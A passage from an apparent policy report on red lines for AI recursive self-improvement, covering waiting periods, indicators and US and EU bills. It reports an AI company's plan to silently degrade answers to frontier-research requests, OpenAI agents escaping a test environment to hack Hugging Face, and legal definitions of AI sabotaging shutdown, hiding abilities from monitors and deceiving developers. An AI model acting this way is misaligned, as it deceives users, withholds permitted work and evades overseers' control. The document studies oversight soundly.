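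Under annawang's proposal, a company may keep training a checkpoint during its wait, because requiring it to stop would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and save up improvements for later. This exemption could be large, since a model can supply some of its own training material by inventing tasks and grading its own attempts. A law against RSI would have to specify whether this counts as ordinary training or as using the model to build a better one.

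### How much time a wait would gain

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of RSI from the point where nobody can stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. He means the calculation to be generous to Anthropic, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that it takes at least six generations to reach the point where nobody can stop RSI.

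In reality, research would continue with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 60 days of work with the old one would achieve as much as 50 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait would lose 10 days of progress. If the new model would double the speed of research, the loss would be 30 days. A 14-day wait would lose about two days in the first case and seven in the second. The loss would recur with each new model and grow if the improvement from one model to the next became larger.

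Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might take off. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, less than half of Häggström's figure, and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates, which use two earlier milestones. The estimates are all medians from very wide ranges.

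| Wait | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The two estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same group's model. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, and calls this assumption generous. A law that covered only significantly more capable models would probably achieve less.

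Even so, 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei hoped for one or two years. If the delay stayed in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months. Amodei's proposal would allow a longer wait, since an agency could extend the period. Others at the AI Futures Project consider a longer wait still. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is to let only AIs trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research.

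Häggström also objects on moral grounds. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but will not impose one that long on Anthropic while its rivals are not bound by it. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay this, and that Anthropic could stop. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. These are mainly reasons not to stop, and they don't justify a wait of 14 days rather than 20 or 30 for a company acting alone. The best defence of the short wait is probably Lifland's, that it lets a company practise the technique before a longer wait becomes necessary.

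### The postponed training run

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Parekh reports that the company wants to use the time to improve alignment and make its model weights harder to steal. He also reports that no incident prompted the delay and that it could be extended. Amodei considers six weeks a long time because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

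Lifland's estimate of the delay's effect is much smaller. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because the delay doesn't stop research. Anthropic's staff and agents can keep finding better methods for six weeks and then use them in the postponed run, which should produce a better model than the run would have in November. OpenAI's restriction on Astra had a similar limitation, because other models used most of the computing power it freed.

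Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Anthropic may lose customers and some of its lead because a model arrives six weeks late, even if the delay barely changes when AI becomes dangerous. The estimate also leaves out the purpose Anthropic gave for the delay. If the company fixes serious weaknesses in its security before it has a stronger model to protect, the delay will have been useful regardless of its effect on the pace of progress. But postponing a training run slows RSI much less than keeping a new model out of research does.

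### Limits on what outsiders can build

A developer can also restrict how customers use its models for AI research. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Willison quotes the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safeguards. Anthropic wrote there that recent models could speed up their own development, so it had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that run large-scale training.

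When Fable 5 received a dangerous request about hacking or biology, it could switch the user to a different model. For requests about frontier AI development, Anthropic instead planned to make the answers worse without telling the user. It would do this by altering the instructions the model received, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or applying a small amount of extra training. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

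Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. The secrecy would also make independent tests of the model's research skills unreliable, because an outside researcher who got a poor result could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or had corrupted its reply. Anthropic walked back the policy after widespread outrage from researchers.

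Secrecy was not the only problem. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard pointed out that Anthropic, then the leading company, was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Howard argued that a company that really wanted to slow RSI would do the reverse, barring itself from using the top model for this purpose and giving everyone else access. The frontier would then, by definition, not advance. (Howard does not actually want to slow RSI, and was criticising Anthropic's consistency.)

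The objection is stronger than the remedy, because a rival only a few months behind could use the top model to build a better one, and the frontier would still advance. But Howard is right that limits on customers don't restrict self-improvement inside the company that has the strongest model, and they may even widen its lead. Anthropic says its current pause on releasing new frontier models will last until its filters against misuse improve. That pause could also widen Anthropic's lead, because the public can't use those models while its own researchers have to wait only 14 days.

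## How the candidate lines compare, and what AI researchers think of them

AI researchers would supply most of the evidence for any of these lines, and the lines would restrict their work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or non-profits. They disagreed about whether there were any red lines for automated AI research.

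### How much weight the interviews can bear

The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. These methods favour people who already had an opinion on the subject. One author sorted the answers into themes, and nobody measured how often a second reader would have sorted them the same way. Claude classified each person's position for the paper's charts.

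The paper also gives two impressions of how worried the researchers were. According to its abstract, 20 of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) repeats that number. Bodkin and colleagues count only 14, using a chart that sorts all 25 by whether they saw automated AI research as a minimal concern, a serious risk or the primary risk from AI. The lower count is safer to use because the chart sorts everyone on the same scale. Fourteen is still a majority, but the group leaned towards people interested in the question.

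Of the 25, 19 expressed a clear enough view on red lines to be included in the paper's chart, which has columns for in favour, opposed and unsure. The paper concludes that researchers are sceptical of red lines and prefer transparency. That overstates the evidence a little, since only five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, though they often brought it up without being asked.

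Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected large obstacles. Someone who expects steady progress can set a red line a known distance ahead, but anyone who thinks a breakthrough is still missing should expect the indicators to move slowly and then jump, perhaps past the line.

The interviews are also dated. One company researcher guessed that a 40-hour time horizon was about five doublings away, which implies a horizon then of an hour and a quarter. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours the following April, so nearly four of the five doublings took about eight months. Opinion inside the companies may have changed too. Field reports that by August 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated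 AI development. The statement asked for more than reports but didn't endorse a particular line.

### Three difficulties with red lines

Supporters and opponents of red lines named the same three difficulties. One is that a line precise enough to enforce tends to match the underlying risk less closely. A forecasting researcher told the interviewers, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion people worry about. A ban on "dangerous self-improvement" covers the right thing, but nobody could say when a company had broken it. A ban on models with a time horizon above 40 hours is much easier to check. But it would prohibit a model that was good at long programming tasks and useless at choosing experiments, and it would miss thousands of agents that sped up research by doing short tasks well.

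Road speed limits also forbid some safe driving and allow some dangerous driving, but they are still useful. Unlike drivers, who can't change how speed is measured, AI companies choose many of the tasks they train on and some of the indices that measure their progress, so a measure could track the danger less closely once a limit depended on it.

The researchers also doubted that anyone could check compliance. One at a frontier developer called it "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify. These objections fit a ban on research, under which governments would interview researchers and track where they work. They apply much less to a waiting period, for which an auditor mainly needs a fingerprint of the model, a date and access to usage logs. Chan and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside AI companies and compare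 them to American nuclear and banking regulators, whose inspectors are intrusive but would strike few people as authoritarian.

Checking gets harder if companies keep their best research models to themselves. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed this, half expected companies to keep the models internal and four expected a public release. Of all 25 interviewees, twelve mentioned the advantage over competitors and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. One former company researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries, in which case a company would do better to use its chips for research than to sell access to the model.

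The remaining difficulty was timing, because a line set too early could hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless when people needed it. A company researcher argued that AI might reach any threshold chosen now without much happening, and that the threshold would then look "pretty silly". Anthropic's old entry-level researcher threshold could be an example. The company dropped it just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved a line because it had been set too early or because it had become inconvenient.

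That is a reason to have someone other than the company set the line and to make the line hard to change. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong, but a company can't get an exception by arguing for one.

### Reporting without a limit

Interviewees who disliked fixed thresholds often wanted companies to report instead. "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines," said one researcher at a non-profit. They usually suggested compulsory reports on how far AI had automated research, as well as more visibility into companies' internal use of AI. In his later essay, Field recommends that Congress question company leaders under oath. He also recommends that a US government body run its own time-horizon benchmark and hold regular anonymous interviews with company researchers.

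Chan and colleagues describe three ways a government could use reports from companies. Data on bottlenecks and on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI would help it judge how likely an intelligence explosion is. Data on AI's share of research contributions and on the growth in efficiency would help it notice an explosion starting. Accounts of how a company decides to expand its internal use of AI, and of what has gone wrong, would show whether people were losing control.

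Anthropic's risk reports are a reasonable test of what reporting achieves when it isn't tied to a limit. Reporting did achieve something here, because METR's reviews exposed a weak argument in the February report and a misleading public statement about the speedup in the August one.

But nobody had to do anything differently as a result. Anthropic's threshold requires only assessment and reporting, so one report may lead only to another. The company itself chose the 14-day wait and the postponed training run that followed in late November. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits.

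The people who might act on a report may also never see its qualifications. METR attached several caveats to its finding that the pace had doubled, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens its summary by stating that Anthropic is developing AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. A legislator who read only that would not know whether the figure was close to any limit.

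The case for reporting alone depends on governments being able to read the reports and decide in time. If a company progressed at five times the old pace, it would make more than a year's worth of progress at that old pace in eleven weeks, the time METR spent inside Anthropic. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare responses beforehand, including limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Such a response, if tied to specified evidence, is very close to a red line.

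They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured. A regulator who decides each case on its merits could do this more easily than one who must apply a published number. Reporting is still worth requiring because every line except the simplest caps needs the data, but it doesn't settle what happens after a company reports.

### The lines side by side

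The table compares the main candidate lines. A false alarm occurs when a line is crossed while nothing dangerous is happening, and the harm it does depends on the response usually paired with that line.

| Line | Early or late warning | Visible to outsiders? | Ease of gaming | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of large training runs | Early; applies before each run | Only with access to company records | Easy if a signature is enough | Low; a short review |
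| Tests of a model's research ability | Early, if done before internal use | Partly; outsiders can test released models | Moderate; weak testing hides ability | High if development stops |
| Acceleration factor | Late, by months | Partly, through public indices | Moderate; baseline and index are open to choice | High; hiring or new chips can trip it |
| Self-sustaining improvement | Early in principle, but nobody can measure it well | No | Easy while estimates depend on assumptions | High if development stops |
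| AI's share of the work | Early | No | Easy; the company defines the tasks | High; a large share can be harmless |
| Failed comprehension audits | Between early and late | Only through embedded auditors | Hard, if auditors are independent | Low; one team pauses |
| Cap on training compute | Early; known before the run | Largely; big data centres are hard to hide | Hard at first, easier as methods improve | Very high; large training runs stop |
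| Cap on research computing | Early | Only through an auditor | Easy; research can pass as safety work | Moderate; slower research |
| Waiting period for new models | Early; applies to every new model | Only through an auditor | Moderate; staff can use late checkpoints | Low; a few weeks or months |

None of the lines does well in every column. Outsiders can see chips and public benchmark scores most easily, but these are very indirect measures of what people fear. The measures closest to RSI, such as AI's share of research and whether improvement sustains itself, depend on companies' internal records. This is the specification problem again, and the only obvious way to reduce it is to embed auditors in the companies.

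The acceleration factor has already produced something like a false alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, a factor of 1.9, which is the same as METR's main estimate for Anthropic two years later. But AI was doing very little AI research in 2024, and Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning. A line at 1.5 would have stopped the industry over a new training method. That might have suited someone who wanted to limit the speed of progress whatever its cause, but it would have been a mistake for a line meant to catch self-improvement.

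The same indicator also lets a company choose between different estimates, as Anthropic's figures of 1.86 and 4.28 for the same release showed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes a third estimate directly from the graph, a gain of about eight points in two months, or roughly three times the old rate. A company with a limit of 2 could honestly publish 1.86, while a critic could publish 4.28.

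Much of the last column depends on the response that an indicator triggers, not on the indicator itself. A high AI share of the work is a very poor reason to halt a company but a good reason to send in an auditor, because an audit does little harm if nothing is wrong.

### Anthropic's 2026 figures as a test case

Anthropic has published more about its own automation than most companies have, so we can check it against most of the candidate lines. Some of the thresholds below come from proposals, and the two set at one half are round numbers.

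| Line | Anthropic in 2026 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself without human approval and assistance | No fully autonomous work in August | No |
| AI can replace an entry-level researcher | One of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could | Probably not in spring; unclear since |
| Progress at twice the old pace | About 1.9 times | Too close to call |
| Progress at five times the old pace | About 1.9 times | No |
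| Each improvement sustains the next | About 0.6 of what is needed, by an outside estimate | Probably not, on average |
| AI writes half of merged code | More than 80% in May | Yes |
| AI leads half of research and development | 26% in August | No |
| Staff can't explain their agents' work | No published audits | Unknown |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Frontier developers had passed this by 2025 | Yes |
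| More than 15% of computing power on capabilities research | No published figure | Unknown |
| New model helps with research within 60 days | Wait of 14 days | Yes |

Three lines have been crossed, and five have not or probably have not. A company could therefore be well past a red line or far from it in the same year, depending on which line a legislator chose. The figure for replacing an entry-level researcher comes from an internal survey that Todd describes.

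The lines already crossed concern how much code AI writes, how much computing goes into training and how soon a new model starts work. No catastrophe has followed, and METR judged the risk of one from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low. A halt triggered by the line on merged code would have come too early for anyone who wanted to stop an intelligence explosion just before it began. Scher and colleagues would not accept this as an objection to their training cap, because they want development to stop long before the danger is close.

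The lines that have not been crossed may be crossed soon. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the share of work that Claude leads rose by five percentage points a month between March and August, and at that rate it would pass one half in January 2027. Anthropic may also be approaching the line on human approval. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as placing the company on the third step of a scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4". On the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents, and people state what they want and intervene only when something looks wrong. Those people might still count as approving the work, but probably not as assisting with it.

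If a line were based on how productive staff feel, whether a company had crossed it would depend heavily on how their estimates were converted into overall progress. Anthropic estimated in the spring that AI would have to raise productivity by about ten times as much as it then did to double overall progress, which suggests an uplift of around 40-fold. Redwood Research guesses that about 5-fold would be enough, if that means each researcher works that much faster, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about 8-fold. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 12-fold on average. If that number is accurate, the company is well past the Redwood and AI Futures Project thresholds but less than a third of the way to its own.

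### An early line for scrutiny and a later one for stopping

A false alarm does harm mostly through the response it triggers, so a drafter can attach a mild response to an early, unreliable indicator and a severe response to a later, more reliable one. For example, a rule might place outside auditors in a company once AI leads a quarter of its research, and stop training once progress reaches three times the old pace. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used a threefold increase to mark extreme acceleration, because even keeping up the existing pace required investment that might not last. Under this two-step rule, auditors would have arrived at Anthropic in August 2026, and the company would still be training models.

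How well a red line works also depends on whether one indicator is enough to trigger a response. Suppose two indicators fail independently, and each gives a false alarm in one year out of five and catches a real explosion four times out of five. If the regulator acts on either one, it catches 96% of real explosions but has a false alarm in 36% of years. If it requires both, false alarms fall to 4% of years, but it misses 36% of real explosions. In practice, a new training method could raise test scores and the pace of progress together, so requiring both would prevent fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests. It makes sense to accept either indicator for an audit, which causes little disruption, and to demand stronger evidence for a halt.

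The two stages have to be far enough apart for the first to be useful. If a company went from a quarter of its research to a threefold speedup in two months, auditors would still be waiting for access. The first stage should therefore give them standing access to the data needed for the second, so that they can update an existing estimate every few weeks instead of starting from nothing as METR did.

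The second stage also needs a rule for uncertain evidence. METR's estimates for Anthropic ran as high as 2.9, so in October the company could just have shown that it was below 3, while a regulator would have come nowhere near showing that it was above 3. Putting the burden of proof on the company is safer, and it gives the company a reason to hand over data that would narrow the range. It would also be sensible to count withheld evidence against the company, at least where it could share that evidence with the regulator in confidence.

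A threefold speedup is still a late indicator, and by the time anyone had confirmed it, the company might be moving even faster. Comprehension audits could link the stages instead. A rising share of AI-led work would trigger more audits, and too many failures would stop the research that staff could no longer explain. This seems the most promising combination, because a false alarm from the early indicator does little harm and the later indicator identifies a problem the company can fix. It would still need a speed limit, because audits of understanding don't limit how fast the research moves.

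One weakness of staged lines is that the early warning can become routine. Anthropic may already have crossed its early-warning threshold without much changing, and a company that had had auditors for a year might persuade a regulator to delay the second stage. A compound rule also gives lawyers more to argue about than a single number does, so it loses some of the crude trustworthiness that the former company researcher saw in red lines. The best protection is probably to set the second threshold, and the response to it, before any company reaches the first.

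## How proposed lines have been written into bills, laws and official guidance

No American or European law in force in December 2026 sets a red line on RSI. Existing laws mainly require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Since July, members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures, including emergency shutdown orders and a permanent ban on superintelligence, but these would apply whether or not AI was improving itself. The one bill specifically about self-improving AI provides only for collecting information.

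### What a drafter must settle

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone defines the terms first. Even in a very simple rule, such as the following, all the words in bold need a legal definition.

No **model** **may** **train** **its successor** without **human** **approval**.

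| Word | What the law has to settle | What a company could do if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether this means one set of weights or also the agents and tools around it | Divide the work among several models |
| May | Who is responsible, since a court can't punish a model | Blame agents that acted without instructions |
| Train | Whether writing the code, producing the data and grading answers count | Let agents do everything except start the run |
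| Its successor | Whether a refined version counts, or a different model built with the first one's help | Call every improvement an update |
| Human | Which person, with what knowledge and independence | Choose someone whose bonus depends on the launch |
| Approval | What the person must read first, and how much one approval covers | Get one signature for a year's work |

"May" is the easiest of these words to overlook. The law has to bind a company or its employees, and specify whether they are liable for what agents do against instructions. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had started a training run instead, the run would have been unapproved, but nobody at the company would have intended it.

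A more precise version might read: *A company that earned at least $500 million from AI last year may not start a training run costing more than $100 million in computing power until a named executive has read a report on which parts of the method AI agents chose, and has approved the run in writing.* This is much easier to enforce, but it exempts a run that costs $90 million and any cheap improvement to a finished model. Lawyers could also still argue about whether an agent "chose" a setting that nobody had thought about.

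The drafter then has to decide what evidence companies must hand over. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommended that developers be able to detect agents starting unauthorised training runs, and that they rapidly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks arising from AI-accelerated research. Disclosure is less useful if nobody can check it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* imagines a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Walmart could comply by reporting an income, but the public could not tell whether the number was right.

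The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for particular kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks. Instead of having to halt, a company that exceeded a threshold would get incentives to move computing power and staff into new applications of AI or into making automated research safer.

Drafters also have to specify who makes the decision, and they can easily leave this vague. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for regulating frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption, under which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the institutions that would do the assessments. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that OpenAI wanted mandatory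 evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, but did not want CAISI to "approve or block deployments". The company would therefore still decide whether to deploy a model, whatever the evaluators found.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These companies must also regularly send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These requirements make the law relevant to RSI, because RSI happens largely through internal use.

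SB 53's rules on loss of control depend mostly on harm. A model evading its developer's control is a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law has no separate rule on automated AI research, so a company could hand all its research to AI agents that work as intended and have no incident to report.

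A company's own threshold for AI research gains some legal force if the company includes it in its framework, because violating the framework can lead to a fine of up to $1 million. But Anthropic spent that much on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's, including on internal use and loss of control. Neither law limits automated research, but New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

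Illinois went a little further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires audits. According to Transformer, the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. This partly answers the Walmart objection, but a company with a weak framework could still pass the audit.

The sponsors of these laws evidently don't think the laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (September 2026) asked the developers to agree on how to pace themselves, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

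### The European code of practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to naming RSI. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of them. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and the Code's description of it includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider.

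Signatories must divide each risk into tiers and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so the rule acts as a capability threshold that can stop work during development as well as block a release. However, each company sets its own tiers and judges its own models, much as it does under its voluntary safety framework. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show its compliance with the Act another way.

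Internal use is a weak point in the EU AI Act because the Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A developer that planned to sell a model in Europe would have to consider its risks before release, but one that kept its best research model in California and sold only weaker models could argue that neither the Act nor the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covered the research model.

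The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI explains that this duty depends on the definition of "serious incident", and that its scope is legally uncertain. The definition lists results such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, so it fits a disaster caused by AI better than a sudden acceleration of AI development inside a company. Even hacking incidents can go unreported. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month.

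### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) is the only bill in Congress that deals directly with automated AI research. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in August. PolicyRisk lists it as H.R. 10180, with the status "introduced".

CAISI tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The bill would allow such an agreement only if the testing covered the model's ability to conduct AI research autonomously and the developer had to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the model was done by AI. The disclosure could include any measure of this the company already keeps, an estimate of how much AI did "without human review", and an explanation of how the company made that estimate.

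The bill includes two of the candidate indicators, a model's research ability and AI's share of the work, but sets no threshold for either, so it would require no action even if AI did all the work.

The amount of work AI does without review is a closer measure of lost oversight than the amount of code it writes. But the bill doesn't define review, so a company whose staff barely glance at each change could report that AI did no work without it. An evaluator might notice this from the explanation of how the estimate was made, which makes the explanation more useful than the estimate.

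The bill's main weakness is that developers can refuse its new conditions. CAISI would then not be allowed to sign an agreement to test the company's model, and the government would know even less than before. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides stresses that the most advanced systems at AI companies are not always the ones the public sees. Yet the bill concerns tests before deployment, so if a company never meant to release its best research model, CAISI would learn about it only when a later model built with its help came up for testing.

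### The AI Kill Switch Act

Unlike the monitoring bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes an enforcement power. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". It applies to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the bill on 23 July.

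A covered incident can be any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- an AI hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which means that the AI pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to obey an order while contesting it. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is less than a fifth of what Anthropic was spending each day on computing in the third quarter. That might not deter a company that expected a few more weeks of research to put it permanently ahead.

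The bill sets its line in the wrong place for RSI. Two of its examples of loss of control, an AI gaining access to its own weights and an AI altering its safety restrictions, come close to the Beijing scientists' line on self-improvement. But both apply only when the AI acts without authorisation. If a company authorised its agents to build their own successor, the Secretary would have no grounds for an order until something went wrong, however fast the agents were working.

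The exemption for tests is also a problem, because an incident doesn't count if it occurs in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill was unveiled days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were taking cybersecurity tests when they escaped, so the company could argue that the incident was exempt. The better reading is probably that the test ended when the agents left the isolated environment, but a court might have to decide this during an emergency. The published text is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure, which may explain the gap. Limiting the exemption to events that stay inside the test environment would fix it.

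The bill also leaves unclear how far an order could reach inside a company. A company falls under the bill by offering a system to customers, and most of the listed powers concern running that system or giving people access to it. The Secretary may order any proportionate action, which could include halting a training run, but the bill doesn't mention training runs.

### Audits and federal testing

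On the same day in July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the bill contains the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released seven weeks earlier. Cybersecurity Dive reports that under the draft, large developers would have to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, give them enough access to company materials, and let them report to CAISI.

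These auditors would judge both whether a company's safety measures were adequate and whether the company followed them, so it could no longer pass an audit by following a weak framework. Transformer found nothing in the draft that would force a company to do what its auditor recommended, though an aide to Trahan said the introduced bill would. If so, an auditor who thought a company's threshold for automated research was too high could make the company lower it. No other bill before Congress offers such a direct way to correct the red lines companies set for themselves.

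In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how companies deploy models, but they could not have enacted their own red lines for recursive self-improvement, because it happens during development.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, explicitly mentions self-modification. Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025 to set up a federal testing programme. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the programme would have to assess systems that could modify themselves to get around human control. Within 360 days, the government would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The text on Congress.wiki includes potential nationalisation among the ways to prevent or manage superintelligence.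 The bill went to a committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter records no later action.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, unveiled the strictest bill on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

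The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

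The permanent ban sets a capability threshold based on general ability, not skill at AI research. A model that was superhuman only at AI research might not have broad enough abilities to meet the first definition, even if it could build a system within months that did. The temporary pause would probably do more to prevent RSI, since it would stop development before anyone had to decide whether a model was superintelligent. How much research it stopped would depend on what "advanced" meant.

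Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong against the first definition, because the word "match" sets the threshold at human level and current models already match people at many kinds of cognitive work. A prosecutor could argue that these kinds of work amount to a broad range, and a company could reply that its model still can't choose a good research project. Criminal law should not leave people to guess whether a model is banned. The second definition is harder to apply to today's models, but testing for it would be difficult, because a system able to overthrow a government might also be able to hide that ability from its testers.

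Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities, so a researcher might also discover that a system was illegal only after helping to build it. A cap on training compute would avoid this.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill anyway. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Cappelletti also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass.

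### Amodei's other principles

Amodei's November essay is an outline for legislation, not a bill. Apart from the waiting period, it has four principles, which go well beyond what he proposed in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed then that models above a certain amount of computing power undergo mandatory outside tests. The tests would have covered hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research, which was included because it could accelerate the other three risks. The government would have been able to block a model's deployment if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

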